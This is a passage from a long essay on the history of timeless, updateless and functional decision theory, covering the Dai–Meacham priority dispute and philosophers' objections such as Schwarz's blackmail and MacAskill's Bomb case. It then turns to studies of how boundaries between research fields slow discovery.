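An agent's decision is also the result of a computation, so it gets a node. In TDT the agent asks what would follow if that node had a different value, and lets the change spread to every copy and simulation, including the forecast in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky also claims that this method corrects a bad prediction. If half of all opaque boxes hold a million, a causal theorist who treats the box's contents as independent of the act expects a 50% chance of the million from two-boxing, but people who two-box in front of a reliable predictor nearly always find the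 box empty.

TDT includes logical dependence but not updatelessness, because the agent still takes what it has observed as given. TDT therefore gives no reason to pay Omega after the coin lands tails. Yudkowsky had admitted on the forum that he had no general theory recommending payment. The summary says that Nesov and Dai may have solved one of TDT's open problems.

The summary names more academic work than the other forum posts. Yudkowsky recommends Judea Pearl's *Causality*, Marion Ledwig's thesis on Newcomb's problem, and the 1985 anthology *Paradoxes of Rationality and Cooperation*, and criticises James Joyce's *Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* for taking its counterfactuals as given. These works are about causation and Newcomb's problem. The summary includes almost nothing from the literature on keeping to plans, though the anthology contains a paper by Gauthier on constrained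 maximization.

Yudkowsky (2010) gave a full exposition in *Timeless Decision Theory*. He presented the theory as an extension of causal decision networks and argued that, on a large class of problems, both causal and evidential agents would choose to imitate a timeless agent if they could. This resembles Skyrms's 1982 suggestion to test whether a decision rule recommends itself.

A reader of the 2009 summary found a case where TDT itself seems to fail that test. You must submit an AI to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. The possible opponents run TDT and know which program you submitted. If you submit a CDT agent, each opponent thinks it is equally likely to be facing that agent or another TDT agent. The opponent's expected payoff is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 from cooperating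 and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Your CDT agent defects and gets 6, whereas a TDT agent would have got 5.

Yudkowsky replied that the example lies outside the problems TDT was designed for, because the opponents respond to how your agent decides and not only to what it does. They might also defect against any CDT agent to discourage people from submitting one, as Tennenholtz's programs defect against unfamiliar texts. He considered who moves first in such a contest another open problem.

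### What Nesov and Dai added

Nesov contributed a case that removes the usual reasons for paying. *Counterfactual Mugging* even stipulates, in a postscript for readers who believe in many worlds, that the coin lands the same way in nearly all of them, so you cannot pay to enrich a real counterpart in another branch. The post refers to two earlier blog entries but no academic work. Yudkowsky at first credited the problem to Drescher's book, then acknowledged that Nesov had devised his formulation independently.

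In the comments on the post, a reader argued that if you want to be the sort of person who does X when Y happens, you had better do X when it does. Gauthier made the same inference in 1986, from a disposition being worth having to the act it calls for being rational. Nobody in the exchange mentioned Gauthier or Parfit's reply to him.

Dai reached the problem differently, through questions about probability and choice in a universe with many copies of an observer. He had been posting about these questions since the late 1990s, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. His posts from 2001 and 2002 include "no need for anthropic reasoning" and "a framework for multiverse decision theory", and he later described a message from March 2006 as an early form of UDT.

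This background helps explain why Dai did not treat updating as obligatory. The agent in the 2009 post has preferences about how a whole list of programs should run, one of which may be our universe. If it values each program's outcome separately, its preferences consist of a weight for each program and a utility for each way that program could run. The weights work like probabilities, but they can also measure how much the agent cares about each program. Learning which program it is in need not change how much it cares about the others. Dai suggests that the default setting should be Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure physically exists.

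Neither McClennen nor Meacham had this reason for ignoring evidence. Someone who cares only about the world they are in can reject it. Dai later acknowledged that UDT leaves out such self-centred values, that humans seem to have them, and that this may be why some of UDT's recommendations look bizarre.

Like Nesov's, the post cites no academic decision theory, and McAllister's short 2011 exposition refers only to Dai's two posts. But in November 2009, soon after publishing the theory, Dai posted about an academic paper on updating, Paolo Ghirardato's *Revisiting Savage in a Conditional World*. *Revisiting Savage* gives a set of axioms that hold exactly when an agent maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule. Dai pointed out that counterfactual mugging and the absent-minded driver violate one of these axioms, and took this as a reason to look for an alternative to updating.

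The discussion of Dai's post also shows that the two ideas can lead to different choices. One participant proposed that an AI should act as its creator would have instructed in a complete table of inputs and outputs. Such an AI pays Omega, because a creator writing the table before the toss would want it to. But suppose two people build AIs for a single prisoner's dilemma in which neither AI can read the other's code. If both builders would defect themselves, they would write tables that make their AIs defect too. Two AIs that treat their moves as outputs of the same algorithm would instead cooperate.

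In April 2010 Drescher found a further difficulty, which arises when the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out the forecast by simulating the predictor. The agent then treats the forecast as a fixed mathematical fact and takes both boxes. A predictor that can foresee this leaves the opaque box empty. Although the agent has set aside its observations, it has in effect updated on the result of its own calculation. In 2011 Dai proposed another version of the theory, UDT2, but the problem of how to be updateless about logic remained.

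### The dispute over priority

Years later, Dai wrote on LessWrong that he found it curious that academia had neither adopted nor reinvented his ideas. Sylvester Kollin replied that similar academic work existed, naming McClennen's resolute choice and Meacham's cohesive decision theory for updatelessness, and Spohn's 2012 paper, Fisher's manuscript and Poellinger's response to Spohn for logical dependence. Another commenter added that resolute choice had been in print since the early 1990s and appears in a standard philosophical encyclopedia, and said it might be worth asking why the forum had not noticed it.

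Dai thought this unfair. He agreed that the components had academic counterparts, and that Meacham's rule amounts to an updateless version of EDT or CDT. But he said no one in the academic literature had combined the components into a single theory before *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares's 2020 paper on FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*. He had come across Meacham's and Spohn's work before and forgotten it, and both had published after his post. He claimed to be the first to combine the components in an explicit formulation, but granted that others on the forum had already been discussing or hinting at them.

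Kollin is right that Dai's updatelessness was not new to philosophy. Meacham's draft of May 2009 contains it, and McClennen had a looser version in 1990. But Dai is right that combining it with logical dependence was new. Kollin suggested that a cohesive decision theory built on Spohn's version of CDT would be more or less UDT, but neither Meacham nor Spohn proposed such a theory. The theory Kollin describes would also differ from UDT in at least one case, since under it two exact copies with no common history would still defect against each other.

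Kollin also asked what was special about this combination, given how many other questions decision theorists could pursue. Dai answered that it had seemed to simultaneously solve many of the problems he was interested in.

### Separating the components formally

Soares and Fallenstein had distinguished the two components informally, under the names "policy selection" and "logical counterfactuals". The distinction becomes exact in the work of MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. A mechanised graph gives each ordinary variable an extra parent that determines how the variable behaves. The act D has a parent D̃, the agent's decision rule, and the forecast P has a parent P̃, the predictor's method. In Newcomb's problem the arrows are

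D̃ → D → money

D̃ → P̃ → P → money

A causal decision theorist sets the act D from outside, which cuts the arrow from D̃ to D, so the act has no connection with the forecast P. An evidential decision theorist observes D, infers D̃ from it, and so learns about P. A functional decision theorist sets D̃, which changes both D and P.

With transparent boxes there is also an arrow from P to D, because the agent sees the result of the forecast before acting. Let U be the agent's utility and o what it observes. Ordinary and updateless CDT then maximise different quantities:

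ordinary CDT: E[U | do(D = d), observation = o]

updateless CDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

The agent now chooses a rule instead of an act, and it no longer conditions on what it sees. MacDermott and colleagues stress that choosing a rule is not enough alone, because an agent that does so while taking the visible million as given will still choose a rule that takes both boxes. The best updateless rule here is to leave the $1,000 if the million is present and take it otherwise. With a 99% accurate predictor, this rule has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

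Whether a theory accounts for logical dependence depends on what it means by "setting D̃". In the copy case, updateless CDT changes the rule on one machine only, while FDT changes it wherever the shared source code runs. There are thus three ways to evaluate a choice (evidential, causal and logical), each with an updating and an updateless form.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Exact copy |
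|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT leaves the $1,000 in the transparent case and defects against a copy. FDT with updating takes the $1,000 and cooperates with the copy. A theory can therefore include either updatelessness or logical dependence without the other, and a causal theorist needs both to get all of FDT's answers.

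MacDermott and colleagues know of no earlier version of FDT with updating, though they note a resemblance to Spohn's work. Yudkowsky's TDT also seems close to it, since TDT changes the output of a computation while holding the agent's observations fixed. But the match is imperfect, because Yudkowsky said that a TDT agent pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, and an agent that took being home as given would not pay.

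The table also gives a reason to doubt that Dai's theory needed a new kind of dependence. Updateless EDT agrees with FDT in all three problems, using only ordinary conditional probabilities. Another case, XOR blackmail, shows how much updatelessness can achieve. Your house may have termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor sends you a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of two things is true: you have termites, or you will pay on receiving the letter. Once the letter arrives, paying implies that you have no termites, so ordinary EDT recommends paying. FDT with updating recommends refusing, because your decision has no effect on whether you have termites.

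If the initial chance of termites is 1%, a policy of paying has an expected cost of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990, because the letter then comes only when there are no termites. A policy of refusing has an expected cost of $10,000, so updateless EDT refuses too. MacDermott and colleagues find that updateless EDT differs from FDT only in problems that some philosophers consider badly defined, such as the smoking lesion, and they think it is probably an adequate substitute. On that view, the evidential version of Meacham's rule was already close to Dai's theory in practice and mainly lacked the explanation.

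Dai has said he originally meant UDT to be evidential, whereas Yudkowsky leaned towards a causal reading. MacDermott and colleagues class UDT as logical because it appears to differ from updateless EDT on the smoking problem. Neither UDT nor FDT has a complete formal definition, so the classification depends partly on what Dai and Yudkowsky intended.

The graphs also clear up a confusion about transparent boxes. Suppose the predictor puts the million in the box if and only if it forecasts that you will take one box, and you decide to take both boxes if you see the million and only one if you don't. Any forecast the predictor makes will then be wrong. Meacham avoids this by excluding such policies. Drescher's neater solution, from 2006, is that the predictor forecasts only what you would do on seeing the million. The forecast then depends on your rule rather than your act, so it can be accurate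 whatever rule you follow.

### The predecessors compared

In the table, "same rule" and "same reason" refer to one component of Dai's theory unless the entry mentions both.

| Predecessor | Updatelessness | Logical dependence | Highest grade reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald (1950), Savage (1954) | Whole plans, ranked by present beliefs | None | Same rule, in part |
| Lewis (1979) | None | Describes replicas, but treats them only as evidence | None |
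| Hofstadter (1983) | None | Shared reasoning | Nearly the same reason |
| McClennen (1990) | Keeps to adopted plans | None | Same rule, in part |
| Gauthier before 1994 | Keeps commitments that were rational when made | None | Same rule, in part |
| Leslie (1991) | None | Similar natures | Nearly the same reason |
| Danielson (1992), Tennenholtz (2004) | Programs fixed in advance | None, since programs read each other | Same verdict |
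| Spohn (2003, 2012) | Only through an early decision | A shared physical cause | Same verdict, and part of the rule |
| Drescher (2006) | One-boxes with transparent boxes, without a general rule | Acts for the sake of things they do not cause | Nearly the same reason |
| Von Korff (2007) | Plans made now and kept | The same procedure gives the same choice | Nearly the same combination, in outline |
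| Nesov (March 2009) | Poses the central problem | None | None, since the post leaves the question open |
| Meacham (draft May 2009, published 2010) | Full | None | Same rule |
| Yudkowsky (summary August 2009) | None | Full | Same reason |
| Dai (August 2009, revised February 2010) | Full | Full | The combination itself |

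## Whether philosophers overlooked the ideas or rejected them

Dai's combination of updatelessness and logical dependence was new in 2009, but it counts as delayed only if it was an advance. Several academic philosophers who have examined the theory, usually in the form of FDT, doubt that it was. Most of their public comments date from 2018 or later, after Yudkowsky and Soares had written the theory up as a philosophy paper. There is little sign that philosophers considered and rejected logical dependence before then. Years before Dai's post, however, Parfit had argued against Gauthier's version of updatelessness, and Arntzenius and colleagues had rejected norms for whole sequences of choices.

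### Schwarz's referee report

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and in 2018 posted an edited version of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He treats whether the theory is right and whether the paper deserved publication as separate questions.

Schwarz's first objection to functional decision theory (FDT) is a blackmail case. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can buy the blackmailer's silence with a single payment of $1. You will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. According to FDT, you should refuse, because the blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people and seldom threatens those who would refuse. Schwarz replies that the threat has already arrived, so you can no longer avoid it. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

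Whether FDT recommends paying depends on how accurately the blackmailer predicts people. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer misjudges people with probability ε. A policy of paying costs $(1 − ε) on average and one of refusing costs $1,000,000ε, so refusing is better only if ε is below about one in a million. With an error rate of 1%, refusing would cost $10,000 on average and paying would cost 99 cents, so an updateless agent would pay too.

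Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT by arguing that agents who follow it end up with more utility. Schwarz answers that this depends on which agents we compare. Among people who already face a demand for $1, those who pay do far better. Among people in general, those who would refuse may do better because they receive fewer demands. He accepts that the second comparison can make sense, and likens it to an engineer's problem of building an agent that gets the most utility over its lifetime. But he says the engineer should avoid FDT if someone is going to punish agents for using it.

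Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such punishments by limiting their claim to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that dilemma. Schwarz points out that a causal decision theorist would call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome also depends on a box whose contents the agent cannot affect. He sees no independent definition of fairness under which FDT always does best.

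In another of his cases, Procreation, you must decide whether to have children. Having them would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than never have existed. You also have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well not have had you, so FDT recommends having them. For illustration, let a comfortable life be worth 100, a miserable one 60 and non-existence 0, and let r be the probability that your father would have remained childless if FDT had recommended it. FDT then values having children at 60 and not having them at 100(1 − r), so it recommends having them if r is above 0.4. A causal decision theorist in your position remains childless and gets 100.

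Updatelessness alone can be enough to make an agent refuse blackmail, as it was for the AI system that traded on the stock market, but Procreation requires both updatelessness and logical dependence. An agent who updated would take its own existence as given, and one who considered only causal effects would see no connection between its choice and its father's. Procreation is therefore an objection to the combination that Dai introduced.

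A reader replied that if predictors are perfect, the cases in which FDT does worse cannot arise, because an infallible blackmailer never threatens someone who would refuse. If predictors are fallible, the reader argued, these cases can arise but are rarer than those in which FDT does better. The reader also argued that in Procreation, the first ancestor to follow FDT would have had no reason to accept a miserable life for the sake of existing, and so would have had no children. Schwarz answered that he had meant fallible predictors all along. He agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he preferred to compare how agents do in a given problem, however they came to be in it, though he could not prove that this test was better. He saw no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in Procreation.

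Another defender, who writes on LessWrong as dxu, argued that someone facing a blackmailer should not assume they are real, because they may be the hypothetical person whose response the blackmailer is considering. In dxu's view, the person's decision determines which they are. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was the real version of himself, and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical.

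Schwarz also doubts that agents need a new decision theory to do well in a world like ours. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to surrender will refuse to pay a blackmailer even if they follow CDT. Someone who cares about their twin's prison sentence as much as their own will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Evolution could have given people such values instead of a different way of choosing. These agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that situation practically never arises.

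None of this was his reason for withholding approval, since he is rarely convinced even by papers that journals publish. He expects a paper to make a significant point, be clear, relate itself correctly to existing work and argue coherently for its claims. He thought this one met only the first standard. Yudkowsky and Soares did not mention Gauthier or Fisher, whose theories closely resemble FDT. He thought they also said too little about how to suppose a mathematical falsehood and described FDT inconsistently. He found much of their criticism of CDT and EDT unoriginal or mistaken.

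Schwarz recommended that the journal accept a resubmission with major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper, which had already gone through one round of revision. Schwarz writes that the reason was mainly that the presentation was "not nearly as clear and accurate as it could be", not that the authors were outsiders. This is one referee's account of one decision, but that referee thought the theory wrong and was still willing to see a revised paper published.

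### Greaves on rigour

Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher and causal decision theorist, made a similar complaint in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. She said that the writing on functional, timeless and updateless decision theory was less precise and rigorous than the work on CDT and EDT. She could not tell whether it contained a genuine competitor to them or "just some intriguing ideas" that might one day lead to one. She saw some merit in other recent alternatives, such as Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, so she was not simply loyal to the two standard views.

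Her criticism applies best to logical dependence, which still has no agreed definition. Updatelessness is easier to make precise, and Meacham published a formula for it in 2010. Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also worked, describes what UDT does in any problem that can be written as a single-player decision tree. It selects the strategy with the highest expected value at the start of the tree, without also requiring that strategy to look best at every later branch.

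### The Bomb case

Demski made this point in reply to the philosopher William MacAskill, whose post *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) contains the best-known objection to FDT. In MacAskill's Bomb case, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put a bomb in Left only if it forecast that you would take Right. It makes one mistake in a trillion trillion forecasts, and it left a note saying that it forecast Right. You are the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

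CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left, because if your algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, and there would almost certainly be no bomb. Before the forecast, a policy of taking Right has an expected cost of almost exactly $100. A policy of taking Left costs nothing unless the predictor makes a mistake, which has probability 10⁻²⁴, and in that case you die. Taking Left is therefore the better policy unless avoiding that death is worth more than $10²⁶ to you. Many people would accept so small a risk to save $100 if offered it in that form.

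MacAskill objects that by the time you choose, the risk has become a certainty. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, on which you should take the act that gives you the most if you know the state of the world and what each act will give you. FDT violates this principle. An agent following the evidential version of Meacham's rule would also take Left, because she would still evaluate strategies by her initial credences.

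Demski compares MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who accepts a bet at excellent odds, loses, and concludes that the bet was irrational. In his view, a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it, and we should judge a policy by its expected value over everything that account allows. MacAskill had questioned this use of the prior with an example in which you expect to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but find after tasting both that you prefer hummus. The prior seems to favour avocado, but Demski replies that it favours the policy of choosing whichever you turn out to like, which here means hummus. MacAskill confuses a policy with a fixed act in this example. Demski does concede that the FDT paper should have defined its standard of success more clearly.

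Another reply under the post points out that MacAskill does not say what the simulation sees. If it sees no bomb in Left, the best policy is to take Left when there is no bomb and Right when there is one, so UDT also tells you to pay the $100. If it sees a bomb, then on seeing one you can't tell whether you are the simulation. A person who cares only about themselves would pay, because they could reason that taking Left will kill them if they are real, and that their choice has no effect on them if they are simulated, since the simulation ends either way. UDT cannot reproduce this reasoning, because its utilities apply to whole histories of the world and don't mark any person in them as "me". Defenders were still answering the case in 2025, when *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* again stressed that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision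 procedure.

MacAskill also raises problems for logical dependence. Suppose Scottish people tend to take one box and English people tend to take two. A predictor could then do better than chance by knowing only your nationality, without running anything like your algorithm. Under FDT, you should apparently take both boxes in this case, although the intuitive case for one-boxing does not seem to depend on the predictor's method. Demski thinks two-boxing may be correct when the predictor's method is this crude.

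Demski finds another of MacAskill's objections more serious. In MacAskill's example, a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. The two machines compute different functions if the sign has its usual meaning in that country, but the same function if it has the opposite meaning. MacAskill concludes that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical system runs until someone interprets it, and so no fact about what FDT recommends. Demski agrees that FDT needs an answer, but thinks anyone who explains consciousness in terms of computation needs one too.

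### Publication and opinion surveys

Another paper on FDT had more success with journals. MIRI's *New paper* (2017) announced a draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus* by Soares and Benjamin Levinstein, a decision theorist at a university. The draft's abstract called the counterexamples to CDT and EDT "fatal". MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) reported that the *Journal of Philosophy* had accepted the paper, and it appeared in May 2020 without the word "fatal" in the abstract. Levinstein and Soares (2020) still claim that FDT solves the counterexamples to both theories. In one of their new cases, the best act is "causally dominated", meaning that some other act would have a better result in every state the agent cannot influence.

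A leading journal was therefore willing to publish work on FDT less than two years after Schwarz described the other paper's rejection. The comparison supports his explanation that presentation was the main obstacle, though it can't show how the journal would have treated two authors from outside the field. Philosophers have since made some use of FDT as a standard of comparison. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a prisoner whose captors wipe his memory between two rounds of warning lights. A red light is evidence that they will torture him. After seeing one, he can pay $1 to make any later light red too. This makes red lights less informative but does nothing to prevent the torture. He should pay according to EDT, but not according to CDT or FDT.

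Surveys suggest that one-boxing was a substantial minority position among philosophers. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 31% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. In the 2020 survey, the figures were about 39% and 31%. The rest gave other answers, such as that they were undecided or did not know the problem well enough. CDT is stronger among specialists, and the introduction to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a 2021 discussion, describes it as the dominant theory among working decision theorists.

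These figures provide very little information about philosophers' views on updatelessness. In the standard Newcomb's problem, EDT and FDT each take one box with or without updating, because the agent has not yet seen what is in the opaque box. Researchers would have to ask philosophers about transparent boxes or counterfactual mugging to find out how many reject updating in those cases. Even then, the answers would not show whether those who rejected it were relying on evidence, causation or logical dependence.

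### Acts, policies and agents

Philosophers and LessWrong users may also be answering different questions. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggests this in an interview excerpt posted as *Christiano decision theory excerpt*. He notes that members of each group disagree with one another about causal and evidential reasoning. The groups differ more clearly over updatelessness, but he considers that dispute largely semantic. Someone building an AI wants to know how it should make decisions, and Christiano thinks that even causal decision theorists would advise against building one that follows their theory, because doing so would have bad consequences. When they call an act "right", they mean that it is the best act in the situation at hand, which is a separate question from how an AI should be built to decide.

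MacAskill draws a similar distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. In chess, checkmate is the criterion for winning, but a player does better by following rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. He proposes "global" CDT, which evaluates acts, characters and rules separately by their causal effects. On this view, defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, yet you should still become a cooperative person if others will respond to your character. This is close to Parfit's view that it can be rational to make yourself act irrationally.

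Applying these questions to the $1 blackmail case shows how much disagreement remains. In the table, the blackmailer is assumed to be accurate enough that refusing is the better policy.

| Question | Causal decision theorist | Updateless theorist using logical dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Which act is rational once the threat has arrived? | Pay | Refuse |
| Which policy is best to adopt before the forecast? | Refuse | Refuse |
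| Which agent should you build, if the blackmailer will study it later? | One that refuses | One that refuses |
| Which agent should you build, if the blackmailer has already forecast what you will build? | One that pays | One that refuses |

The two sides therefore agree about the middle rows, as Christiano expects, but disagree about the last one, so their dispute is only partly about words. A causal engineer has no reason to give up $1,000,000 for the sake of a forecast that nothing can now affect. Global CDT also gives you no reason to pay Omega if you first hear of counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed tails, because changing your character can no longer earn you the prize.

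Some of FDT's defenders also deny that they are merely doing engineering. In *Comment on decision theory*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI writes that the institute studies decision theory because counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination expose gaps in our understanding of good reasoning, not to make AI systems "decision-theoretic". Philosophers also ask what good reasoning is, and the abstract of *Cheating Death in Damascus* presents FDT as a rival to CDT and EDT rather than as a design for machines.

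The July 2026 post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* tries to avoid the dispute over the word "rational". It invites readers to make a "great commitment" now to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Someone who has made this commitment refuses to pay the blackmailer and takes Left in the Bomb case, out of loyalty to their past self. They need not believe they can change the past, or that burning to death is rational. A causal decision theorist can accept the reason for making the commitment, but only for forecasts made after it. The post replies that hardly anyone has predicted people's earlier selves in enough detail for this to matter. The old objection to resolute choice also applies, since someone facing the bomb can still ask why they should keep the commitment.

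Demski has recently argued that the dispute is about more than which question to ask. He defines a decision problem as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns what happens to an agent who uses it. We can check whether the agent's beliefs in the problem match what would happen. They can match for any procedure in the transparent-box problem, but in the smoking lesion problem they do not match for an agent who knows it follows CDT. Such an agent knows it will smoke whether or not it has the lesion, so the correlation between smoking and the lesion in the general population does not apply to it.

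By this standard, the updateless policy is the best one in the transparent-box problem and in counterfactual mugging. Demski adds that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so a theory of rational choice should not set some of the agent's decisions against others. He acknowledges as a drawback that UDT requires specifying the agent's prior, whereas EDT requires only the agent's current beliefs and CDT requires those and some causal information. He also allows that an agent that cares only about what happens in the actual world might reasonably refuse to pay Omega.

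The disagreement has continued despite these arguments. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog writes that nearly all analytic philosophers sympathetic to the LessWrong community think it often makes philosophical errors, especially about decision theory.

### Dai's later doubts

Dai himself now doubts whether UDT is the right approach. He suggests in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that MIRI may have made a mistake by presenting FDT to philosophers as a clear advance. Philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had said that this line of thought reveals new problems.

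One of Dai's doubts concerns indexical values, which refer to oneself, such as wanting money for *me*. Suppose someone is about to make an exact copy of you. Afterwards, copy 1 can give up $1 so that copy 2 receives $10. If you are selfish and think you are equally likely to become either copy, you would want copy 1 to pay, because the policy is worth 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50 to you. Once you find that you are copy 1, you would rather keep the dollar. UDT avoids this conflict by giving the agent utilities over whole worlds, in which both copies count. Dai says this only assumes the problem away, since humans do seem to have indexical values.

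A second difficulty arises when agents who use logical dependence meet others who don't. Suppose 90% of a population follow UDT and 10% follow CDT, nobody can tell which is which, and random pairs play a single prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the UDT agents cooperate, each gets 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 on average, more than the 1 they would get if they all defected. But each CDT agent gets 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Gauthier faced a similar problem with straightforward maximizers who pass for cooperators. Dai asks what the CDT agents' advantage implies for a theory that supporters often defend by pointing to how well its followers do.

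Dai also worries about commitment races, in which each agent tries to fix its policy before the others so that they must adapt to it. For agents who can predict one another, the outcome may depend on who stops calculating first, and it is unclear how an agent could be updateless about the results of its own calculations. UDT also assumes that an agent can inspect its own source code and work out how its decisions relate to those of others. Humans cannot do this, so it is not clear how they should apply the theory. Dai knew of no definitive solution to any of these problems when he mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress.

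## What studies of research show about barriers between fields

Dai combined ideas from several literatures, and researchers who study science have measured some of the ways boundaries between fields slow such work. Most of their evidence comes from medicine, engineering and the natural sciences, and most of it is correlational. Nobody can randomly assign scientists to narrow or broad careers, so some of the differences below may come from the kinds of people who choose each.

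### Connected findings in separate literatures

Two findings can be in print for years without anyone reading both. Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, called the result "undiscovered public knowledge". According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, he looked for literatures that shared no articles because their researchers were unaware of one another. These literatures might yield something new if someone studied them together.

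His best-known example, from 1986, concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold cuts off the blood flow to the fingers. *EpiphaNet* describes the reasoning:

1. A few articles on Raynaud's syndrome reported that patients' blood was unusually thick and that their red blood cells were less able to change shape.
2. These reports suggested that the wider literature on blood might contain a link to something useful.
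3. Articles in that literature whose titles did not mention Raynaud's showed that eating fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible.
4. Fish oil might therefore help people with Raynaud's syndrome, which nobody had previously proposed.

Doctors at Albany Medical College soon reported a trial and published the full results in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to take fish oil or olive oil capsules, then cooled their hands to provoke attacks. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time before an attack had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. Among patients with no underlying disease, the doctors could no longer provoke an attack in 5 of 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. Swanson took an early report of the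 trial as support for his view that separate literatures are a source of new knowledge.

The trial was small, and one success doesn't show how many such links remain undiscovered. The four steps also make the discovery look easier than it was. When *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked possible links to Raynaud's syndrome by the number of shared intermediate topics, fish oil came 1,025th. Magnesium, which Swanson had linked to migraine, came 166th on the migraine list. According to the same paper, Swanson found neither link through an open-ended search that started from the disease. Someone who searched that way would have had to reject many other candidates first.

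### The burden of knowledge

Reading a second literature takes time, and the economist Benjamin Jones argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones 2008) that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. People can respond by studying longer, or by mastering a narrower area and relying on colleagues for the rest.

Jones tested this using 2.9 million US patents granted between 1963 and 1999 and the ages of about 55,000 inventors. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999. Among people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone became about 6% less likely per decade to switch fields between one patent and the next. Team size increased in all 36 technological categories Jones examined, and switching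 became less common in 34.

He then compared areas with more and less accumulated knowledge. To estimate how much knowledge a patent built on, he counted the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents that built on more knowledge had larger teams, and lone inventors who held such patents were less likely to change fields. But people started inventing at about the same age in all areas, with an average of 29 in 31 of the 36 categories.

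Jones explains this with a model in which people choose careers partly for the income. If one field took far longer to enter than another but paid no better, people would avoid it, so the amount each person studies evens out across fields. That amount is the breadth of the person's expertise multiplied by the depth of knowledge in the field. If the depth doubles and people study no more than before, each can cover only half the breadth.

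The model fits the patterns, but the data do not rule out other causes, such as changes in how companies organise research. The inventors whose ages Jones could find were not a random sample. The data also cover inventors rather than academics, although Jones points out that doctorates have been getting longer and co-authorship more common.

### Publishing and careers

Someone who has learned two fields still has to publish. The sociologist Erin Leahey and two co-authors studied about 900 scientists at US research centres with links to industry, along with their roughly 30,000 articles. They scored each article by the fields of the works it cited:

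score = 1 − Σ sᵢⱼ × pᵢ × pⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of references in field i, sᵢⱼ is the similarity of fields i and j on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sum runs over all pairs of fields, including each field with itself. Suppose half of an article's references are to sociology and half to anthropology, and the two fields have a similarity of 0.8. The article's score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.8) = 0.1. If the two fields had a similarity of 0.1 instead, the score would be 0.45.

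A 10% increase in a scientist's score was associated with 7.7% fewer articles over a career and 6.9% more citations. The link with fewer articles also held when the team compared different years in the same scientist's career, so fixed differences between scientists do not fully explain it.

In *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity*, Leahey (2017) expected peer review to explain the lower output of interdisciplinary scientists, but found little sign that it did. Articles with high interdisciplinarity scores did not spend longer under review. Among working papers posted online, those that journals eventually published drew on a wider range of fields than those that remained unpublished. The difficulty seemed to come earlier, while people were learning new material and trying to understand their collaborators. Output fell less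 for scientists who kept working with the same co-authors. Scientists who wrote in different fields but did not combine them in one paper published more than average.

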